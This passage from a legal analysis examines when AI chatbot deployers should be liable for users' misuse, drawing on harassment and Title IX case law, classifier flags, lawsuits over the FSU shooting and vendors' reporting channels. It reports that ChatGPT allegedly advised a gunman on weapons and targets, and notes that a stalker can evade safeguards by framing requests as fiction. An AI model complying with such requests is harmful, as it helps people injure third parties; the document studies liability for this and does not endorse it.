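The two tests also treat an employee's failure to complain differently, which the court did not discuss. Swinton never used the formal complaint procedure. The employee manual told him to go first to his supervisor, who was Stewart, or else to the company's president, whose name he said he did not know. He was also afraid of Fosdick, who carried a pistol. In a vicarious liability case, the company could have tried to prove that his silence was unreasonable. Under the negligence instruction, he could win without having complained, because Stewart had seen the harassment himself and company policy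 required him to report it.

Copying the employer defense exactly into negligence law would change little. The employer has to prove it took reasonable care, and a company the jury has just found careless in its response cannot do that. The jury would consider the same conduct twice, with the burden of proof on a different side each time. A defense for deployers would make a substantial difference only if it were more generous than the employers' version.

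Suppose that users harm 100 people and that the deployers took reasonable care in 60 of those cases. If deployers were vicariously liable, all 100 victims could recover, and a defense for careful deployers would reduce the number to 40. Under negligence, at most 40 could recover even without such a defense. Any defense that lowers the number further must excuse careless deployers, for example ten that ran good complaint desks but released their chatbots without adequate testing. Those deployers would benefit twice, from the requirement to prove fault and from a defense that excuses some of it.

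### The model's own part in the harm

Comparing Mark to a customer leaves out the chatbot's role. The deployer's system wrote the messages to Anna and the false report about her mental health, whereas a shop does not write the insults its customers shout at cashiers. Image generators contribute even more, since a user may need only a photograph and a short instruction to produce a fake nude. On this argument, the deployer resembles the maker of a dangerous product, or a firm whose employee caused part of the harm.

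The model resembles an employee more than Mark does. The deployer chooses the model, gives it standing instructions, can record what it writes, earns money from its work and can withdraw it. If a ghostwriting firm's employee had written the messages for Mark, knowing what they were for, the firm would probably be vicariously liable, because writing for clients was her job. If he had convinced her that they were dialogue for a novel, she might have done nothing wrong, in which case the firm would not be vicariously liable. Courts would have to decide how to apply that distinction to software, which has no legal liability of its own.

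At least one court has treated software as doing more than carrying out its users' instructions, though in a different setting. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) discusses Derek Mobley's suit against Workday. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform, was rejected every time, and sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because its software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Chang would distinguish such a vendor from one that only supplies a tool, such as a database that does not score applicants.

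A chatbot that composes a false clinical report seems closer to the scoring software than to the database. But the case is of limited help to Anna, because Title VII's definition of an employer expressly includes "any agent," and Workday was allegedly carrying out a task that employers had delegated to it. Similar reasoning would make Mark's deployer liable for its own part in what he did, but a court would have to find a basis for that in tort law.

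Such a basis could come from a wider version of negligence. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, defends negligence as the main source of liability for AI built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, proposes that courts extend it in two ways:

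- Courts should expand the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing.
- They should adopt a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability. If a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the company was careless.

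The wider duty would address one of Anna's main difficulties, since most of her harm is emotional and reputational. Whether it covered her would depend on what the user had asked the chatbot to do. Helping a man who says he wants to frighten his former partner looks like wrongdoing by a person, but writing innocuous messages that he later misuses does not. The malfunction doctrine fits her case less well, because a chatbot that follows a stalker's instructions is working as its user wants. She would have to argue that people can legitimately expect it to refuse. If a court agreed, she could reach a jury without first finding out how the company had trained and tested its model.

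The main objection is that the makers of general-purpose tools should not be liable for their users' wrongdoing. The writing skills that helped Mark also help people draft complaints to landlords and novels about stalkers. A company that had to pay for every harmful use, but received only part of the value of the good ones, might restrict its service more than is good for the public. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. He also warns that the prospect of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that tort law cannot replace regulation before release.

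The objection is persuasive against holding deployers liable for all misuse, but less so against a negligence claim over what the chatbot itself wrote, because a jury can consider the tool's usefulness and ask whether refusing a particular request would have left other users worse off. The maker of a word processor doesn't write a stalker's messages and has no easy way to refuse them. A chatbot company may be able to prevent its system from writing them, at least when the user has made his purpose plain.

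Anna could therefore complain both that the deployer let Mark keep his account and that its chatbot should have refused to write the messages. A good reporting system and a quick response would largely answer the first complaint, but not the second, even if the deployer closed Mark's account within an hour of hearing from her.

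## When a deployer counts as knowing of misuse

A deployer can close Mark's account within an hour of hearing from Anna, but it may have been able to find out about him weeks earlier. Its computers process every word he types, even if no employee reads it. A knowledge-and-response standard therefore needs a rule for when the company counts as knowing, and American law has several.

### Four levels of knowledge

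| Level | Meaning | What Anna might prove |
|---|---|---|
| General awareness | The company knows that some of its users do harm | The deployer had publicly warned that stalkers use chatbots |
| Constructive knowledge | Reasonable care would have revealed the wrong | Mark's account produced hundreds of threats, and a sensible review would have found them |
| Willful blindness | The company strongly suspected the wrong and deliberately avoided confirming it | A manager suspected Mark of stalking someone and told staff not to open his chats |
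| Actual knowledge | Staff were aware of the particular wrong | An employee read Mark's chats and understood what he was doing |

Courts generally treat a willfully blind defendant as if it had actual knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it, so carelessness is not enough.

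The "knew or should have known" test for harassment by coworkers includes constructive knowledge. If racist graffiti stays on a break room wall for a month, the employer can't escape liability by showing that no manager went into the room.

### The stricter rule for schools

Title IX, a 1972 law, forbids sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money. In Gebser v. Lago Vista Independent School District, decided four days before Faragher and Ellerth, the Supreme Court ruled on when a student harassed by a teacher can recover damages from the school district under that law.

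According to the opinions on FindLaw, Frank Waldrop, a Texas high school teacher, had a sexual relationship with a student, Alida Star Gebser, who did not report it. In October 1992 the parents of two other students complained to the principal about Waldrop's remarks in class. Waldrop apologized at a meeting the principal arranged. The principal told him to be careful but did not inform the superintendent, who handled the district's Title IX matters. Three months later a police officer caught Waldrop with Gebser, and the district fired him.

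Gebser's lawyers argued that the district was liable either because Waldrop's position had aided him or because the district should have known of his misconduct. The Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It required proof that an official with authority to correct the problem had actual knowledge of it and responded with "deliberate indifference." The principal lacked that knowledge, because a complaint about classroom remarks did not alert him to a sexual relationship. The district had no harassment policy and lacked the grievance procedure that federal regulations required, but the Court held that this failure proved neither knowledge nor indifference.

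Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected that the ruling gave school boards a reason to "insulate themselves from knowledge about this sort of conduct." He pointed out that a district could escape damages even if every teacher in the school knew, as long as none had the authority to act.

Justice Ginsburg joined his dissent and wrote another, proposing a defense much like the one now proposed for AI. She would have excused a district that proved it had an effective, publicized policy for reporting and redressing harassment, and that using it would probably have helped the student without "undue risk, effort, or expense." But she offered this defense as an exception to the broad liability in the dissent she had joined, which would have held the district liable for Waldrop's abuse whether or not any official knew of it. A bill that gave deployers both an actual-knowledge rule and a reporting defense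 would combine the majority's protection with hers.

In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same standard to harassment by other students. A classmate allegedly groped LaShonda, a fifth grader in Georgia, and made sexual remarks to her over five months. She told her teachers repeatedly. When she and other girls tried to speak to the principal, a teacher turned them away, saying the principal would call them if he wanted them. The school took more than three months to let her change seats, and the harassment ended only when the boy was charged with sexual battery, to which he pleaded guilty.

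The Court allowed the case to proceed, again by a vote of five to four, because the suit blamed the school board for its own decision to do nothing about harassment it knew of. The majority limited such claims to cases where the school has "substantial control over both the harasser and the context." A deployer would often lack that control even if it knew all about the misuse. For example, it controls Mark's account but not the phone and the workplace where his messages reach Anna.

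Deployers can't assume that the schools' rule would protect them in an ordinary tort suit. The Court based that rule on Title IX, under which schools accept conditions in return for federal money. It also relied on a provision that makes agencies notify a school and seek voluntary compliance before cutting off its funds. The Court said in Gebser that its ruling did not affect claims under state law, and it noted in Davis that state courts "routinely uphold" claims that schools negligently failed to protect students from one another. Deployers would get the schools' rule only if a legislature or a state court adopted it for reasons that don't depend on Title IX.

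### Why general awareness did not make Twitter an accomplice

In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They relied on a federal law that makes people liable for aiding and abetting international terrorism if they knowingly provide substantial assistance. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the group was recruiting on their platforms, and that their recommendation systems had helped it find an audience.

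The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The group had used services open to almost anyone, and the companies had treated it much like their other users. In *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (Stanford HAI, 2023), Peter Henderson attributes the result partly to the difficulty of determining whether the companies knew that their platforms were aiding the specific attack. He expects the same difficulty with AI. If a terrorist group used a chatbot to write recruiting material, its victims would struggle to prove that the model's creator knew of that particular use. The creator could also argue that the group broke the causal chain by using elaborate prompts to get around the model's safeguards.

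The decision is less helpful to deployers than it first appears. Taamneh concerned platforms that carried other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes its answer to each request. More importantly, aiding and abetting requires conscious participation in someone else's wrong, and negligence does not. Knowing that some customers are stalkers doesn't make a deployer Mark's accomplice. But it does make stalking foreseeable, and a jury in a negligence case can ask what precautions a company with that knowledge should have taken. (In Cox v. Sony, a copyright case, the Supreme Court considered an internet provider that knew much more, because record companies had sent it notices about particular customers.)

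### Whether an unread flag is knowledge

Many deployers use classifiers to check conversations. These programs estimate how likely a text is to belong to a prohibited category, such as threats. The deployer chooses the score at which the program flags a conversation. Depending on the category and the score, the system may block the answer, suspend the account or queue the conversation for an employee to read. OpenAI, for example, said in August 2025 that when it detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts, and that it might tell the police if the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

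A reviewer who opens Mark's chats and understands them gives the company actual knowledge. Until then, the company has only a computer-generated score that perhaps nobody has looked at. Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* describes a lawsuit in which this difference could matter. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, killed himself in October 2025 after becoming attached to Google's Gemini chatbot. His father alleges that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but did not restrict it. The case does not concern misuse, because Gavalas harmed himself rather than someone else, but a victim of misuse could make the same argument.

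Under Gebser's standard, 38 unread flags would probably not count as knowledge, because no official with the power to act was aware of them. Even a flag that someone had read might be too vague, since "sensitive content" covers a great deal. The Court held in Gebser that a complaint about a teacher's remarks did not give notice of his far more serious misconduct.

Constructive knowledge is a better fit, because a company that builds a program to find dangerous conversations and then leaves the results unread has trouble arguing that it could not have discovered the conversations. Commercial law treats unread mail similarly. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a company that leaves a notice unread in its mailroom counts as notified from the time the right person would have seen it if the company had exercised due diligence.

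The company's best answer is that most flags are wrong. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A classifier that flags 90 percent of the planners and one in every thousand other users would produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would identify a real threat, so a flag is weak evidence that the person flagged is planning violence.

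A flag can still be a good reason to look. If each flag took five minutes to read, the company would need about 210 full-time reviewers, which a business with 100 million users might well be able to afford. A service with 100,000 users and the same error rates would need one person for about a day a week. The company could also start with the highest scores or with accounts that are flagged repeatedly. A jury could reasonably excuse a deployer for missing a single weak flag but blame it for ignoring the thirty-eighth strong one. A deployer that lets the same classifier suspend accounts automatically can hardly argue that the flags are too unreliable for an employee to review.

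Courts would also have to decide whose knowledge counts. A deployer might hire an outside firm to review flags but not let the firm's workers close accounts. Under a rule like Gebser's, those workers could read all of Mark's messages without their knowledge counting as the deployer's, just as a teacher's knowledge might not count as the school's. Employment law is stricter. In Swinton, what a supervisor had seen counted against the company.

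The information may also be divided between two companies. If a small firm builds its chatbot on another company's model, the developer's classifier may flag Mark's requests while only the small firm knows who he is and can close his account. Neither company has both pieces of information unless the developer passes the flag on, and a rule about knowledge would have to specify whether the developer must do so.

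### The Florida State University lawsuit

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded six. Prosecutors said the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had got advice from ChatGPT on his choice of weapon and ammunition, on whether a gun would be effective close up, and on where and at what time of day he could find the most victims (Fortune, 2026). According to the authorities, it also told him that an attack can attract more media attention if children are involved (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

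Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said in a statement, because it had happened before. This is a claim of general awareness about violent users as a group. OpenAI could accept it and still argue, as it does in its motion to dismiss, that it could not have known what Ikner planned. The company has also said publicly that ChatGPT gave him factual information that was available to the public and did not encourage him.

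Whether the information was public affects how much ChatGPT contributed to the attack, but not what OpenAI could have learned from the conversations, since a person who asks only for public facts can still reveal why he wants them. To show constructive knowledge, Joshi would need to prove that the exchanges pointed clearly enough to an attack and that reasonable monitoring would have found them in time. A person may have an innocent reason to ask when a student union is busiest, but the question looks much more suspicious if he also asks about ammunition and how to get media attention for an attack on children, particularly within a few days.

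Hindsight makes that judgment harder. Investigators read Ikner's chats knowing what happened afterward, while a reviewer beforehand would have seen them among those of novelists, gun owners and criminology students. It would be fairest to compare his chats with others that OpenAI's systems flagged in the same period, and to look at what its staff did about them. Joshi doesn't have those records, which OpenAI holds, so if a court required her to describe actual knowledge in detail in her complaint, she might lose before she could ask for the evidence to prove it. A more lenient rule on knowledge would at least give her access to the records, but it would also put more companies through expensive evidence gathering in cases that turn out to be weak.

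No ruling on OpenAI's motion had been reported by early December 2026, and a ruling may not settle the question of knowledge. The judge could dismiss the case on the ground that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone, whatever it knew. The parties also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT wrote. Joshi has told the court that the amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

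Other courts may reach the issue first. Reese Gourley has filed a separate suit against OpenAI (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). The state of Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them among other things of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The reasoning in Taamneh would be a stronger defense to that accusation than to a negligence claim, but a state court applying state law would not have to follow a decision about a federal terrorism statute. In September 2026 a federal judge sent the state's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

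OpenAI flagged and suspended the killer's account before the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, so it would find it harder to argue in the resulting lawsuits that it did not know of the misuse. In *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, Harrison Dupré (2026) counted 30 new suits over the attack.

### Would an actual-knowledge rule make companies look less?

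Justice Stevens's worry about school boards applies more strongly to deployers. A school can't easily stop teachers from noticing what happens in the corridors, but a deployer can lower its legal exposure by raising the score at which its classifier flags a conversation, or by employing fewer reviewers. Lior expects that companies with a duty to act on worrying content might monitor less for this reason. Henderson identified a related problem with Section 230. The more a company shapes its model's output to make it safe, the harder it may be for the company to argue that the words came from someone else.

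Willful blindness already covers some companies that avoid looking for misuse. It would apply to the manager who tells staff not to open Mark's chats, but probably not to a company that never hired enough reviewers. The plaintiff would have to prove that someone strongly suspected the wrong and acted to avoid confirming it, and a company can have many innocent reasons for a tight budget.

Companies also have reasons besides negligence suits to look for misuse. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images once they have actual knowledge of them, but does not require them to search. Many large services, including OpenAI, search anyway. An actual-knowledge rule therefore need not stop monitoring, though this case is unusually favorable to it. Software can recognize known images by comparing them with a database, almost nobody defends the material, and a company that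 became known for hosting it would suffer badly. A stalker's letters are harder to recognize and attract much less publicity.

Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn, which would begin only when an AI system has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the flag. The proposal is based on Tarasoff, the 1976 California decision behind the rule for psychotherapists mentioned earlier. Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. Requiring human review would spare companies from acting on every false alarm. But it would also recreate the incentive Lior warns about, because a company could avoid the duty by not reviewing its flags. The proposal would work better with a separate obligation to review the most serious flags within a set time.

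### Would constructive knowledge lead to surveillance?

If deployers are liable for what they should have known, they may try to learn as much as possible about what their users do. People tell chatbots about their marriages, their mental health and violent thoughts they will never act on. In the example above, reviewers would read the private conversations of about 100,000 harmless people each week to find 900 dangerous ones. Some of the harmless users would lose their accounts or have to explain themselves to the police, and others would stop confiding in the service. The most determined wrongdoers could switch to a model that runs on their own computers, where no deployer can watch them.

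Lior argues that a duty to act is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because therapists have strict confidentiality obligations and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. But the lack of such a law is also a reason for caution, because chatbot users have little protection against a company that reads or shares too much, whereas a therapist who breaks a confidence has professional rules to follow.

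The strongest reply to the privacy objection is that constructive knowledge depends on reasonable care, which doesn't require reading everything. A jury can count the loss of privacy, like the expense, as part of the burden of a precaution. Many deployers also run classifiers already, so a duty to read their most serious flags would add much less surveillance than a duty to start scanning. But it is doubtful that juries would give privacy enough weight, because they would see a plaintiff who has suffered a terrible injury and would not hear from the users whose conversations stayed private. Company lawyers would probably advise too much monitoring rather than too little.

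A legislature could reduce that pressure by treating a deployer as knowing only what a reasonable review of its own serious flags and complaints would have revealed. On its own, this rule would favor companies with no classifier, since they would have no flags to review. The legislature would also need to set a minimum standard of detection for large services, with an exception for those that limit access to conversations for genuine privacy reasons. Courts would then have to decide whether a company deletes chats to protect its customers or itself, even though the software may be identical in either case.

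Even a well-run system of this kind could miss Mark. He can tell the chatbot he is writing a novel, ask for one message at a time, and never type Anna's name. Each request might get a low score, and a reviewer who opened the chats might believe him. Anna knows the messages are real, so in cases like this her report may be the first reliable evidence the company gets.

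## What makes a complaint channel adequate

Anna's report can help only if it reaches someone who can close Mark's account. Employers sued for harassment often cite a complaint procedure that the victim did not use or that did not help her. Federal appeals courts have decided when such a procedure was adequate to support the employer defense. Their cases involved restaurants, a supermarket, a parcel company and a flooring manufacturer, but a web form can have many of the same defects.

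### Procedures that victims could not use

Samekiea Merriweather had recently turned 16 when she took her first paid job, at a Burger King in Milwaukee. The general manager, Tony Wilkins, who was 35, rubbed against her, tried to kiss her and offered her money to go to a hotel with him. Judge Posner described her attempts to report him in the Seventh Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. V & J Foods, Inc.* (2007). She complained repeatedly to the shift supervisors and the assistant manager, who did nothing. She asked the assistant manager for a number to call, and he gave her a wrong one. When she told him so, he said, "Well, I don't know then." Her mother then came to the restaurant to complain, and Wilkins fired Merriweather.

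The employee handbook told staff to complain to the "district manager" without explaining who that was or how to reach him. Some employees confused that title with Wilkins's title, "general manager". Pay statements carried a hotline number for anyone who wanted to "comment" about the company, but Wilkins did not know where on the statement to find it. Shift supervisors were supposed to forward every complaint to the general manager, who was supposed to report himself if the complaint was about him.

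The trial judge dismissed the harassment claim because Merriweather had not used the official procedure, and the Seventh Circuit reversed. Posner rejected the company's argument that an employee's age and education were irrelevant. He said a business that chooses to employ many teenagers must suit its procedures to "the understanding of the average teenager," though it need not tailor them to each employee. He accepted that a business need not adopt an unreasonably expensive procedure, but thought a notice in the staff room with a toll-free number would cost very little. The company had the burden of proof and had offered no evidence about cost. Posner also refused to blame Merriweather for her mother's failure to work out the procedure. The mother was an outsider, as Anna is, and he thought confronting the supervisor was as much as anyone could expect of her.

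In *E.E.O.C. v. Management Hospitality of Racine, Inc.* (2012), the Seventh Circuit described a pancake restaurant in Wisconsin where new employees watched a video about harassment and signed a policy that told them to report problems to "my manager or company representative." The policy gave no names or contact details, and the restaurant kept the signed copies in a locked cabinet. A poster listed phone numbers for emergencies, including floods, armed robberies and a "discrimination claim," but the two teenage servers in the case could not remember seeing it.

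Shisler and Powell both reported an assistant manager, Rosalio Gutierrez, for groping and propositioning them. The other assistant manager called Shisler and two colleagues "silly girls," and the general manager cut Powell short. The district manager started investigating about two months after Shisler's first complaint, when he heard that a private investigator working for her lawyer was interviewing servers. By then Gutierrez had quit. The district manager fired the general manager for ignoring the complaints.

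A jury found for both women on harassment. The Seventh Circuit upheld that part of the verdict, although it reversed a ruling that made an affiliated management company liable too. The judges thought the jury had enough evidence to find that the written policy was unclear and that the managers had not carried it out. They also thought a jury could reasonably have sided with the employer, which had a policy and eventually acted on it.

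### Supervisors who saw and said nothing

UPS had a better policy. The Sixth Circuit's *Clark v. United Parcel Service, Inc* (2005) lists four features that an effective policy should have at a minimum:

- Supervisors must report harassment.
- Employees can complain informally as well as formally.
- A victim can bypass a supervisor who is harassing her.
- The company trains its staff in the policy.

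The UPS policy had all four. Sandra Clark, an administrative assistant, alleged that her department's manager, Eli Brock, had harassed her for about two years, sometimes in front of other supervisors. She said her own supervisor once laughed along with him, and that others shrugged when she asked how he got away with it, one of them explaining, "He's a manager." UPS denied that any supervisor had seen the harassment or heard a complaint. The company learned of Brock's behavior while investigating promises he had made to a trucking contractor, and then let him resign instead of firing him.

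UPS argued that the supervisors had no duty to act because none of them outranked Brock. The judges disagreed because the company's policy required every supervisor to report harassment to the appropriate managers. They revived Clark's claim so that a jury could consider whether the policy had worked. Her colleague Rhonda Knoop lost because the judges thought Brock's conduct toward her was too sporadic to be unlawful.

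Two months later, the Eighth Circuit was more lenient in *Williams v. Missouri Department of Mental Health* (2005). Two employees argued that the state agency's policy did not require all supervisors to report harassment, and that a supervisor had failed to pass on another woman's complaint. The court still found the policy reasonable without a trial. The agency had named several people who could receive complaints, let victims skip the chain of command, and prohibited retaliation.

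### Who has to receive the complaint

Melody Holden and Connie Madray worked at a Publix supermarket in Okeechobee, Florida. They said the store manager, Ronald Selph, groped and kissed them. At a party for a departing colleague, Holden told an assistant manager that Selph's touching made her sick. A month or two later, she described an incident to another assistant manager over dinner. The two women eventually went to the district manager, who met them a day after they asked for an appointment. Publix demoted Selph and moved him to a store in another city.

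In the Eleventh Circuit's *Madray v. Publix Supermarkets, Inc.* (2000), the women argued that Publix had known about Selph since the conversation at the party and had responded too slowly. The court ruled for Publix. The company's policy named the people who could receive complaints and gave their phone numbers, and the district manager visited the store every week. Assistant managers were not on the list, so telling them did not count as telling Publix. The court also found the conversations too casual and vague to require action.

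Naming a recipient for complaints can also hurt a company. In Breda v. Wolf Camera, another case from 2000, the Eleventh Circuit explained that an employer has actual notice once an employee complains to the person its policy designates. If courts treated a deployer's report form the same way, the company would have actual knowledge of Anna's report as soon as it arrived, even if nobody read it for a month. The company would then have trouble claiming ignorance of the report, though it might still claim ignorance of an unread flag.

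Under Clark and Madray, companies benefit from naming few people to receive complaints. UPS required every supervisor to report harassment and was held responsible for what any of them saw, while Publix named a handful of managers and was not held responsible for what the others saw. But the Eleventh Circuit also said that an employer can't use its own policy to make giving notice harder than the law requires, and it relied on the fact that Holden and Madray knew whom to contact. Anna has no handbook telling her whom to contact, so it would be unfair to ignore a clear report from her because she sent it to the deployer's sales department.

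### How much a written policy proves

Lynne Barrett worked for Applied Radiant Energy, a Virginia flooring manufacturer. The company conceded that a vice president, Richard Ramsey, had harassed her. She told at least seven coworkers, a police officer, two lawyers and the chief executive's son, but none of the company's twelve managers. The company learned of the harassment while investigating Ramsey's use of the phone and fired him within a week. A jury awarded Barrett $5,000, but the trial judge overturned the award.

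In *Barrett v. Applied Radiant Energy Corporation* (2001), the Fourth Circuit held that distributing an anti-harassment policy is "compelling proof" that an employer took reasonable care. An employee can rebut that proof only by showing that the employer adopted or administered the policy in bad faith, or that the policy was "defective or dysfunctional." If courts applied this rule to AI, a deployer could prove much of its defense by publishing a form for reporting misuse.

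The same court has required more in other decisions. A year before Barrett, it wrote in *Williams v. Spartan Comm* that a policy must be "both reasonably designed and reasonably effectual." In 2006 it considered a case involving BFI, a waste company. A shop steward there testified that managers had never addressed the numerous complaints of racial harassment he brought them. BFI had distributed a policy and run training seminars, but according to Shanoff's *No Guarantees*, the judges held that an employer loses the defense if its policy was ineffective. Barrett had never complained to a manager herself and had no comparable evidence of how her employer had treated earlier complaints. Anna would lack such evidence too, because other victims' reports are in the deployer's files.

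### Six tests for a channel

These cases, with Faragher, yield six tests:

1. The people who need the channel know about it. The Vorys' *Labor and Employment Alert*, from a law firm, describes a further case, Pullen v. Caddo Parish School Board, as a reminder that posting a policy on a backroom bulletin board is not enough.
2. They can use it. Posner gave the example of workers who do not speak English and receive an explanation only in English.
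3. They can bypass the wrongdoer.
4. Their complaint reaches someone with the power to act on it.
5. They can complain without suffering retaliation.
6. The channel works in practice.

Courts do not apply these factors as a checklist, and the Missouri case shows that they disagree about how much evidence of failure should send a case to a jury. But a legislature could start with these factors to define a reasonable channel.

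### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer victims

OpenAI warns in *Our commitment to community safety* that it may prohibit the use of its services for threats, intimidation and harassment, so Anna's complaint would concern a plausible breach of its rules. She could try the web form at OpenAI's *Report Content*, since the published instructions do not limit it to customers. The company also promises in *Transparency & content moderation* to respond to "external notices" as well as reports from users. OpenAI has other forms for complaints about its compliance with online safety laws in Britain and Australia, but it addresses those to users in those countries.

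Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* explicitly invites members of the public to report content. It mentions content that another user shares publicly and content that the person reporting receives "in a Claude output." If Mark used Claude, Anna received Claude's text from him and not in a conversation with the chatbot. It is unclear whether that counts as receiving it "in a Claude output."

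| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone who is not a user report? | Apparently, through the web form | Yes, though the instructions may not cover private misuse |
| What evidence does the company ask for? | Web addresses where available; for illegal content, a detailed explanation and, if possible, the specific law | For safety problems, enough detail to replicate them |
| Is there a deadline for review? | No; the aim is "as quickly as possible" | None stated |
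| Does the reporter get a reply? | An acknowledgment, and news of any enforcement "as appropriate" | None stated |
| Can the reporter appeal? | None stated; the appeal is for people the company has acted against | None stated; banned users can appeal |

Most of the routes are designed for someone who can see the conversation. OpenAI lets people report from a chat, a shared link, a customized version of the chatbot or an advertisement inside ChatGPT. To report a post on one of OpenAI's forums, they paste a link to it into the web form. The French company Mistral AI tells people in *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* that reporting content gives it access to "your input and output." Anna can't see Mark's private chats and has only the messages he sent her.

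The requests for evidence raise a similar problem. An engineer at Anthropic can replicate a bad answer by entering the same prompt, but Anna never saw Mark's prompts. In 2025 Anthropic described its user safety mailbox as a place to report "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses from Claude," which suggests it was meant for improving the model. OpenAI makes naming the specific law optional, but warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. A frightened person without a lawyer could easily give up. By Posner's reasoning, a company that knows stalking victims will use its form should design it for them.

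Victims can bypass the wrongdoer more easily here than in a restaurant, because Mark has no say in how the deployer handles complaints. But if the deployer is itself the wrongdoer, such as a small firm selling an app for making fake nude images, victims need a way to reach the developer of the model it uses.

Retaliation is a more serious concern. Anna doesn't work for the deployer, so it can't fire her for complaining, but she may be afraid of Mark. OpenAI keeps reports confidential and notifies the "content owner" when it acts on one. If Mark learns that he has been banned the day after Anna confronts him, he may still guess that she complained. He should get an explanation, because some bans are mistaken, but the deployer can tell him which rule he broke without mentioning a report. It could also ask Anna whether she is in danger and warn her before it notifies him.

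Both companies also warn against unfounded reports. OpenAI says submitting "manifestly unfounded notices" may lead to action. Anthropic reserves the right to stop processing notices from users who frequently submit such reports, but promises a warning first. Some protection is necessary because Mark could file false reports to get Anna's account closed. But a warning can discourage honest victims. In the Racine case, the restaurant's policy stressed the seriousness of knowingly making false accusations, and the Seventh Circuit held that a jury could infer that the owners had added this language to deter complaints. Anthropic's wording is less likely to deter honest victims because it applies only to people who frequently submit unfounded reports.

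There is little public evidence of how well these channels work. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's form to report 20 ChatGPT answers about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. In two weeks they received one reply, which did not identify the report it concerned, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*. The test was small and is weak evidence about Anna's situation, because all the reports came from one account and concerned the chatbot's own answers rather than another user's misuse. OpenAI may also have reviewed reports that it did not answer. But a victim who gets no reply cannot tell whether to wait, write again or go to the police.

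Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Those figures show that a deployer can run a large-scale review process for people it has banned, but they don't include how many reports the company received from victims or how many bans began with one. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system for user reports, but only for the features that this European law on online services covers. A deployer using a defense modeled on the employers' version would have to prove that its channel worked, so it would need to record how many reports victims made and how many bans began with them.

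### When the victim doesn't know whom to tell

An employee knows who her employer is and usually knows who is harassing her, so the courts in these cases never had to consider a victim who knew neither. The woman suing OpenAI in California found out that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT. Anna, however, has hundreds of messages from invented people. Mark copied the text from the chatbot and sent it by phone, so nothing in the messages identifies a chat she could report.

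Even if Anna suspects Mark and guesses that he used a particular chatbot, he may have opened his account under another name. He may also have used a small firm's service built on another company's model. She might then recognize the model's style and write to the developer, but only the small firm knows who Mark is.

To use the defense, an employer has to prove that the victim unreasonably failed to complain, and it was not unreasonable for Anna to fail to contact a company she could not identify. In its basic form, the proposed AI defense would require only that the deployer had a working channel and no reason to know about Mark. The deployer would therefore be best protected against claims from the victims who were least able to find it.

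### What a channel would need

The simplest improvement would be to accept the messages as evidence. A deployer that stores its chatbot's answers could search them for distinctive sentences from Anna's messages and find the account that produced them, without anyone reading other customers' chats. The search would fail if Mark had rewritten the text or the deployer had deleted its copy. A stalker could also use the search to learn whether a woman had written her anonymous posts with a chatbot. The deployer should therefore act on a match without telling the reporter whose account it found.

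Anna would still have to know which deployer to ask. A provenance mark, a signal in the content that shows which system produced it, could narrow the choice. For images, the mark may be a label stored in the file, which a screenshot removes, or a pattern hidden in the picture. For text, one method hides a pattern in the choice of words. As the model writes, a program uses a secret key to divide the available words into two halves and makes the model favor one. The halves change from word to word, so a reader notices nothing.

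Ordinary text would contain about 50 percent green words. Suppose marked text contains 75 percent. A marked message of 20 words would then have about 15 green words instead of 10, but roughly one in 50 ordinary messages of that length would have at least that many by chance. Marked text of 200 words would have about 150 green words instead of 100, which ordinary text would reach by chance less than once in a billion tries. One short threat would therefore prove little, but a detector could test Anna's hundreds of messages together.

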